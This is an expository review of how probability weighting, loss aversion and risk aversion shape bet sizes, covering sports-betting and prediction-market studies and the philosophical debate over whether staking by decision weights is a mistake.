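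Kopřiva then used the bet sizes to test whether people weight probabilities linearly. If they do, and the rest of his model is right, θ should be the same whether or not an event has a strong favorite. In tennis, the estimates were 0.0004 for matches with a strong favorite and −0.0013 for matches without one. In soccer, they were 0.0003 and −0.0004. People staked less on strong favorites than risk-neutral bettors would, and more on slight ones. Kopřiva rejects linear weighting and suggests that bettors underweight large differences in probability and overweight small ones.

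The test rejects the whole model, which also assumes exponential utility, correct beliefs and a single typical bettor. Any of these assumptions could be responsible for the rejection. Kopřiva points out that limits on how much people can bet would also hold down stakes on strong favorites. Horse racing showed the opposite pattern, with θ at −0.0008 for races with a favorite and −0.0002 for races without one. He attributes this to the lower probabilities in races with many horses.

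The model also does not explain why anyone chose these stakes. It compares two bets of the observed sizes and leaves out the option of not betting. If both bets lose money on average, a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs would stake nothing on either side. Kopřiva's bettors did bet, so they must have enjoyed it, disagreed with the odds, or valued risk in a way that his θ does not capture.

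### Loss aversion among sports bettors

Bet sizes matter even more for estimates of loss aversion. Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020), in *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, studied 36,609 American football and basketball games. Their data gave the proportion of bets on each team but not the amounts, so they inferred relative bet sizes by assuming that bookmakers make the same profit whoever wins. Suppose a winning bet returns $1.25 per dollar on the favorite and $4.50 on the underdog, stake included. Under this assumption, if each team attracts the same number of bets, the average bet on the favorite must be 3.6 times as large.

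Moskowitz and Vasudevan's estimates of λ ranged from 1.5 to 3.2 when they assumed equal bets. When they used the inferred bet sizes, the estimates fell to between 0.92 and 0.95, meaning that losses counted for slightly less than equal gains. The average bet was larger on favorites, although a loss-averse person should be reluctant to risk a lot on a favorite for a small profit.

A λ below 1 is not surprising among people who regularly bet on sports. The standard bet against the point spread risks $110 to win $100, with about an even chance of winning. If gains and losses get equal weights and the value exponent is 0.88, a person accepts this bet only if λ is below about 0.92. Someone with a higher λ might still bet for fun or because she thinks she can beat the bookmaker. But many loss-averse people will not bet at all, so these estimates do not apply to the general population.

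Even with varying odds and inferred bet sizes, Moskowitz and Vasudevan could not separate probability weighting from curvature. When they fixed the exponent of the value function at 0.7, the best-fitting γ was 0.68. For other exponents, the best-fitting γ was also 0.02 to 0.03 below the exponent, and the fit was about equally good. A lower exponent makes large payoffs less attractive and a lower γ makes small chances more attractive, so these effects offset each other in a choice between a favorite and an underdog. They note that comparing three bets instead of two could separate the parameters, but their data did not allow that comparison.

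With equal exponents for gains and losses, the power value function implies staking either nothing or everything, so the bettor in the model would never choose the average bets that Moskowitz and Vasudevan used to estimate her preferences. The average bet on favorites may also be larger because different people back them, such as wealthier or professional bettors, rather than because individuals stake more when they back a favorite.

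In *Heterogeneity in Risk Preferences*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2013) used the betting histories of individual customers in a sports market to estimate how utility curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting vary between people. Curvature alone could not explain the bettors' choices. Two-thirds of them showed loss aversion, and all of them showed probability weighting. On average, they were risk averse over gains and risk loving over losses, as prospect theory predicts.

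This is the best evidence from real betting that weighting matters for individuals. It conflicts with the λ below 1 that Moskowitz and Vasudevan found, although the two studies cover different bettors and use different methods. Nobody tells sports bettors the true probabilities, so a customer who consistently overestimates outsiders' chances can look like one who knows those chances and overweights them.

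### The same bias without probability weighting

The favorite-longshot bias can arise even if nobody weights probabilities. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (Whelan, 2023) models bettors who are risk neutral and right on average about each team's chance of winning, but who disagree with one another. Bookmakers know the true chance and add a margin to cover costs and profit.

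Suppose the favorite has an 80% chance and the margin is 5%. A bettor backs the favorite only if she puts its chance above 84.2%, and backs the underdog if she puts that chance below 78.9%. If beliefs are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, about 29% of potential bettors back the favorite and 44% back the underdog. The margin discourages more of the favorite's supporters because they have less to win.

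Even if bettors loved long shots, risk-neutral bookmakers would offer odds with the same expected loss on both teams, because any bookmaker who gave worse odds on the underdog would lose customers to a competitor. But bookmakers who dislike risk worsen the underdog's odds and improve the favorite's to protect themselves against the large payouts that follow an upset. The resulting pattern resembles the one in 56,004 professional tennis matches between 2011 and 2022. In such a market, the bias reflects the bookmakers' attitude to risk more than the bettors'.

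At racetracks with pooled betting, the odds depend on how much money people put on each horse. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) estimates that a bet at even money there returns 85 cents on the dollar on average, and a bet at 30 to 1 returns 63 cents. Tracks also publish morning-line odds, which are a forecast for each horse. According to *Parallax and Tax*, this gap in returns arises if some bettors believe the forecasts, even if no bettor loves risk or overweights small chances.

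Another common explanation is that bookmakers shorten the odds on long shots to protect themselves from bettors with inside information. Whelan (2025), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, finds that when a small fraction of bettors are insiders, the relative prices of favorites and long shots hardly change if ordinary bettors are right on average.

Moskowitz and Vasudevan found evidence against some of the explanations based on beliefs by comparing two kinds of bet on the same games. A moneyline bet is on which team will win, at odds that depend on the teams' strengths, whereas a spread bet has a nearly even chance of winning in any game. The tenth of moneyline bets with the longest odds lost 22.6% on average, while the tenth on the strongest favorites lost 0.5%. Spread bets on the same games showed no such pattern.

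If bettors were too optimistic about weak teams, both kinds of bet should show the bias. Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that preferences, especially probability weighting, are the more likely cause. Bettors could still judge the expected margin of victory correctly but overestimate how much results vary, which would make upsets seem too likely and affect only the moneyline. Moskowitz and Vasudevan consider this implausible because bettors judge other features of the games so well, but they cannot rule it out.

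They also tested a model in which bettors are risk neutral and disagree. It fitted the prices but not the number of bets, because far more people backed the most extreme underdogs than backed moderate ones. If disagreement were the only reason to bet, extreme underdogs should attract only the few people with the most extreme views.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades of $1 contracts on Polymarket. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents, which corresponds to odds longer than 9 to 1, would have lost 19 cents per dollar if they had held their contracts to the end, though the margin of error includes zero. Buyers who paid 90 cents or more would have earned 0.8 cents per dollar.

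The return on cheap contracts depended on how Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted them. When they gave every contract equal weight, cheap contracts lost 6.3 cents per dollar. When they first grouped the contracts by event, such as the contracts on each candidate in a presidential election, and gave each event equal weight, cheap contracts earned 4.1 cents per dollar. In politics and cryptocurrency, long shots lost money and favorites made money whether they weighted each contract or each dollar equally, but this was not true of sports.

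The accounts with the strongest record of buying long shots kept buying them and made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, but they lost no more per dollar than other buyers of cheap contracts. If a fixed taste for long shots explained the bias, one might expect a stable group of people to bear the heaviest losses. The result still does not rule out probability weighting, since people who share the same weighting curve could take turns buying.

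### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could separate weighting from risk aversion by giving each participant a sum of money and a series of bets with stated probabilities and net odds. She chooses a stake for each bet, to the cent, and may choose zero. She sees no results until the end, when one randomly chosen bet determines her payment. This removes the carried-over balance that affected the coin game, along with most of the temptation to react to earlier wins and losses.

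The probabilities and odds must vary independently. If every bet is fair, for example, ln o is the negative of the log odds of winning, so their slopes cannot be estimated separately. The bets should include long shots, favorites at short odds and both sides of some even-money bets. Letting people stake more than $7 would help, because a stake at the upper limit shows only that the person wanted to bet at least that much.

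Some bets are much more informative than others. In the earlier comparison, the expected-utility maximizer's and the weighted bettor's stakes differ by $1.96 on an 80% chance at net odds of 0.5, but by only 98 cents on a 70% chance at net odds of 2. If a person's stake on the same bet typically varies by $2 from one occasion to the next, the first bet would need about four repetitions to put the predictions two standard errors apart, and the second about 17. A real study would need more, because it would also have to estimate θ and the form of the utility function.

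If an experiment pays for only one of 30 bets, picked at random with equal chances, a 70% chance of winning a particular bet is only a 2.3% chance of being paid for winning it. A participant who weights this overall chance will stake differently than she would on a single bet. Giving each person just one bet avoids this problem, but then researchers can compare only groups, whose averages can hide large differences between people.

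The instructions could describe the money to some participants as already theirs and to others as part of the final payment, to test whether the framing changes their stakes. A γ below 1 does not by itself show why sensitivity to probabilities is low, so varying how clearly the probabilities are described would test whether noise is the cause.

A recent data set comes close in some respects. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, published 4,486 decisions from laboratory and online experiments. In some tasks, participants knew the exact mix of colored balls in an urn and stated the most they would stake to enter a draw. But the prize was fixed, usually at 100 Czech crowns or 100 points, so a larger stake did not increase the winnings. It improved the chance of entering the draw, because only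 about half the participants got in and higher stakes had priority. A sensible stake therefore also depended on what other people might stake.

Experiments in which people divide a budget between two assets are closer in structure. If one asset pays only when an event happens and the other only when it does not, every division of the money amounts to a bet, and changing the assets' prices changes its odds. If each participant were given several stated probabilities, such an experiment would provide both slopes needed to calculate γ.

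## Whether it is a mistake to stake by decision weights

Prospect theory and expected utility theory conflict over the best stake only if someone recommends the weighted stake. Tversky and Kahneman did not recommend it, but the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may weight outcomes in a similar way.

### Independence and the abandoned plan

The main argument against weighting relies on the independence axiom, under which a person's preference between two gambles should not depend on a part they share. If the shared part occurs, she gets the same result whichever gamble she chose, and if it doesn't, only the parts that differ matter.

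Decision weights can violate this. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the bettor will receive the $7 bonus. If she gets it, she can keep it or stake all of it at even money on a team with a 60% chance of winning. Her decision weights have b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. For simplicity, suppose also that she values money linearly.

| When she decides | Keep the $7 | Stake the $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knows whether she gets the bonus | 20% chance of $7, worth $1.63 to her | 12% chance of $14, worth $2.45 |
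| After she has received it | $7 for certain | 60% chance of $14, worth $6.60 |

Beforehand she plans to bet, but once she has the money she prefers to keep it. An expected-utility maximizer would make the same choice both times, because the 20% chance scales down both options equally.

If the bettor foresees her change of mind, she knows that waiting will leave her with a 20% chance of $7. She would therefore pay up to 81 cents of her own money to place a binding bet in advance, which gives her a 12% chance of $14. Yet she could have the same chance for free by waiting and then betting.

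Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information in this way. Here, she would rather choose without knowing whether she gets the bonus. Wakker assumes that the information changes nothing else, such as her tastes or the effort of deciding. He acknowledges that a critic could call this circular, and that the argument may be better understood as a proposal about what decision theory should require.

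*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how someone could exploit the same preferences. Suppose the bettor has already placed the bet, and a friend plans to offer to cancel it if the bettor gets the bonus. The bettor knows she would accept, so she pays the friend 50 cents now not to make the offer. She could have kept the bet for free by declining the offer later. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) make a similar argument against avoiding bets with unclear probabilities, which include most sports bets.

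The example also assumes that the bettor multiplies the two chances before weighting them. If she weights each stage separately, the planned bet is worth only $1.54 to her, so she plans to keep the money and later keeps it. But then she values a 12% chance of $14 differently depending on whether it comes in one stage or two.

### What the weighted stake costs

A single $7 bet involves no later choice, so nobody can exploit her in this way. Staking by decision weights can still leave her worse off if the weights are a mistake. Suppose her utility function is exponential with θ = 0.157, and she would agree on reflection that she should use the true probabilities. The table compares her best even-money stake with the stake she chooses using decision weights with b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. The value of each stake is how much it adds to her certainty equivalent, calculated with the true probabilities.

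| p | Best stake | Weighted stake | Value of best stake | Value of weighted stake | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.29 | $0 | $0.13 | $0 | $0.13 |
| 0.7 | $2.70 | $0.48 | $0.56 | $0.18 | $0.38 |
| 0.8 | $4.42 | $1.51 | $1.42 | $0.78 | $0.64 |
| 0.9 | $7.00 | $3.06 | $3.25 | $2.11 | $1.15 |

Refusing to bet on a modest favorite costs her little, because the bet was worth only 13 cents. Her error costs more with a strong favorite, even though she does bet on it. Small errors cost little at any probability. At p = 0.8, staking $1 too little costs 8 cents, and staking $2.90 too little costs 64 cents.

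She also makes the opposite error. On a 10% chance at fair odds of 9 to 1, she stakes 33 cents when she should stake nothing, which costs her about 7 cents.

These costs depend on θ. If θ is 0.069, the weighted bettor also stakes the full $7 at p = 0.9, so the error costs nothing there. At p = 0.6, the error costs 30 cents.

The table's figures also rest on expected utility being the right standard. Judged by the bettor's own decision weights, the $3.06 stake at p = 0.9 is worth 71 cents, while staking the whole $7 is 44 cents worse than not betting. The table therefore cannot persuade a bettor who thinks the weights are part of what she wants.

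### Buchak's defense of weighting

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by diminishing utility, which is not Bob's reason.

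In Buchak's theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, a person starts with the worst outcome of a gamble and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of its probability. For the $7 bet this gives

u(7 − s) + r(p)·[u(7 + o·s) − u(7 − s)].

This is the prospect theory formula for the gains frame, with r in place of w, but r is interpreted differently. It represents how far she is willing to risk a worse outcome for the chance of a better one, not how likely she believes she is to win. Buchak argues that rationality does not dictate this attitude, just as it does not dictate how much she should value money.

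One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p², which makes a 50% chance of $100 worth $25 to someone who values money linearly. A person with this r bets at even money only when p is above 0.707. With θ = 0.157, she stakes $1.83 at p = 0.8 and $4.62 at p = 0.9.

The sequential argument applies to her too, as the philosopher Rachael Briggs has argued. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* gives two possible replies. If a person is a series of selves, each deciding only for the present, then the bettor before the draw cannot choose for the bettor after it. Neither of them could choose the free 12% chance of $14 at any single moment, so neither made a mistake. If she is instead one agent over time, she can make a plan and stick to it, so she does not need to pay anyone.

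*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the second reply. Sticking to the plan means choosing something she no longer prefers. If making the plan changes her preferences, she escapes exploitation only by giving up the preferences in question. The first reply is consistent, but she still ends up 50 cents poorer, even though none of her selves is at fault.

Richard Pettigrew objects that a person who uses decision weights values her options less accurately. Suppose one bet gives 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, another gives 100 if it lands tails, and not betting gives 50. An expected-utility maximizer values each option at 50, while a person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors of these values add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility maximizer and 6,250 for the person with r(p) = p². Buchak replies that the value of a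 bet is not meant to be an estimate of how it will turn out. Adding up squared errors also treats errors about good and bad outcomes alike, while the person with r(p) = p² does not. But Buchak concedes that we can no longer see this person as trying to estimate the value of her options accurately.

Briggs also objects that such a person cannot easily break a decision into parts. For example, suppose she values money linearly and is waiting on a separate coin flip that will win or lose her $100. She should accept a small even-money bet whenever p is above 0.618, compared with 0.707 without the coin flip. To advise her on a $7 bet, one would need to know about every other risk she faces. An expected-utility maximizer with exponential utility can ignore unrelated risks.

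### Does the defense cover the inverse S?

Buchak requires only that r never fall as the probability rises, so her theory allows an inverse S. But the reasons given for weighting concern people who care more about the worst outcome or more about the best. An r that is convex throughout gives extra weight to the worst outcome, and one that is concave throughout gives extra weight to the best. A person with an inverse S is cautious about likely gains and eager for unlikely ones, so she does not consistently favor the worst outcome or the best.

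Either a convex r or an inverse-S r can produce the choices Allais described, since both are steep near certainty, so those choices are not evidence for one shape over the other. Buchak, however, writes that they require a convex r.

One could argue that a person may reasonably give extra weight to both the worst and the best outcomes, out of fear and hope. Kenny Easwaran has extended Buchak's theory so that it can give priority to the worst outcome, the best outcome or both. His extension shows that this attitude is mathematically coherent, but it doesn't show why anyone should have it.

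The defense therefore supports pessimism better than it supports low sensitivity. With b = 0.7 and full sensitivity (γ = 1), the weighting curve is convex, and a bettor with θ = 0.157 stakes 16 cents at p = 0.6 and $5.86 at p = 0.9. Pessimism alone accounts for most of the reduction in the stake at p = 0.6. At p = 0.9, it lowers the stake only from $7 to $5.86, and low sensitivity lowers it further to $3.06.

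### When one distortion corrects another

Another defense is that weighting, though a distortion, offsets a different one. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, consider a person who accepts or rejects gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. Her value function flattens out for large gains and losses, as in prospect theory. They ask which decision weights would earn her the most on average.

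Suppose a bettor values a gain of x dollars at √x and a loss of x dollars at −√x. She is offered a 20% chance of winning $5 and an 80% chance of losing $1, for an expected profit of 20 cents. If she uses the true odds of 1 to 4, the gain counts for √5/4, or 0.56, against 1 for the loss, and she refuses. If she also takes the square root of the odds, the gain counts for √5/2, or 1.12, and she accepts. Teaching her to use the true odds would therefore make her worse off.

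More generally, if both value functions have exponent a and losses count λ times as much as gains, the ratio of her two decision weights should be λ·(p/(1 − p))^a. She then accepts a gamble exactly when its expected profit is not negative. This ratio follows the log-odds form of the weighting curve, with γ = a and b = λ.

The first half of this prediction fits the average estimates surprisingly well. Imai and colleagues' mean ρ of 0.33 corresponds to an exponent of 0.67, and their mean γ is 0.68. The match could be a coincidence, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.61. If the theory is right, people with more curved value functions should also distort probabilities more. Herold and Netzer checked this with estimates for 45 countries and found a correlation between the two of 0.23 for gains and 0.02 for losses, which is weak support.

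The second half fits badly, because loss-averse people should be optimistic about gains, with b close to 2, but the average estimate is 0.98. Herold and Netzer also simulated gambles with two gains and two losses, and found a best elevation of about 0.68 when λ was 1.5. They consider the resulting curve strikingly close to the empirical one. However, they apply it to the chance of doing no better than a given outcome, whereas prospect theory weights gains by the chance of doing at least as well. Under prospect theory's convention, their elevation is about 1.47, which is again optimistic.

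The argument also gives little support to the $7 bet. In a gains frame, the curved utility function and the low weight on a favorite both reduce the stake, so their effects add up rather than cancel. In a mixed frame with these power functions, the corrected bettor follows the expected-payoff rule and stakes everything at p = 0.51, which is best only if a person should maximize her average winnings.

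Limited precision could also make distorted weights useful. Herold and Netzer cite a model by Steiner and Stewart in which people who misjudge gambles at random tend to choose the ones they have overrated, and weighting corrects for this. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues instead assume that people make random errors when comparing two gambles. In their simulations, a person earns more if she exaggerates the differences between small prizes and between small probabilities. This moves the values of many closely matched gambles further apart, so a random error is less likely to reverse the comparison.

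But the best weighting curve in these simulations is concave throughout. An inverse S appears only when Juechems and colleagues also penalize gambles for being unpredictable. Their penalty lowers the value of an even chance of $100 from $50 to about $15, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students gave it a median value of $36. Much of the caution in the resulting curve therefore comes from the goal they assume.

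They tested the model in two experiments with 200 people in total. About half played the gambles they chose, while the others received the expected payoff for certain. A concave curve better described the choices of people who faced no risk, while Tversky and Kahneman's formula worked better for people who faced risk. But in one experiment, the typical γ for people who faced risk was above 1, which gives the opposite of an inverse S, as the model had predicted for those gambles. The results are better evidence that people adapt their weights to the task than that an inverse S is generally best.

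### Correcting utilities before giving advice

If weighting is a mistake, an adviser should recommend the stake that maximizes expected utility. To find that stake, the adviser has to measure the bettor's utility function, usually by asking her about gambles. Her answers will reflect her decision weights as well as her utility. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using prospect theory to remove the effects of weighting and loss aversion from the answers, then using expected utility theory to give the advice.

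Suppose again that the bettor has θ = 0.157, b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. The table shows what happens if the adviser skips the correction and treats her answers as those of an expected-utility maximizer.

| Question | Her answer | Inferred θ | Advice at p = 0.6 | Advice at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sure sum is as good as a 50% chance of $14? | $2.90 | 0.224 | $0.90 | $4.90 |
| What sure sum is as good as a 10% chance of $14? | $0.96 | 0.062 | $3.25 | $7.00 |
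| What chance of $14 is as good as a sure $7? | 92% | 0.346 | $0.59 | $3.17 |
| Any of these, with the correction | | 0.157 | $1.29 | $7.00 |

Without the correction, the recommended stake at p = 0.6 ranges from 59 cents to $3.25, depending only on which question is used. Two of the three questions make her look more risk averse than she is, because she underweights likely gains, while the 10% question makes her look less risk averse than she is.

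Discrepancies like these led Bleichrodt and colleagues to propose the correction. In their experiment, it removed the difference between asking for a sure sum and asking for a probability. In *The predictive validity of prospect theory*, a later study of health decisions, Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) found that utilities measured with prospect theory predicted risky choices better than utilities measured with expected utility theory, but did not predict choices between present and future health any better. This makes it less certain that the corrected numbers measure how much people value outcomes in general.

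The adviser also needs to know the bettor's weighting curve. Bleichrodt and colleagues use standard estimates, and recommend the correction when the adviser cannot resolve inconsistencies by talking to the person. But standard estimates can be wrong for an individual bettor. Suppose her true curve has b = 0.98 and γ = 0.68, and the adviser asks the 50% question and corrects her answer using b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. The adviser then recommends a stake of about $2.00 at p = 0.6. Without the correction, the recommended stake would have been $1.26, only 3 cents below her best stake.
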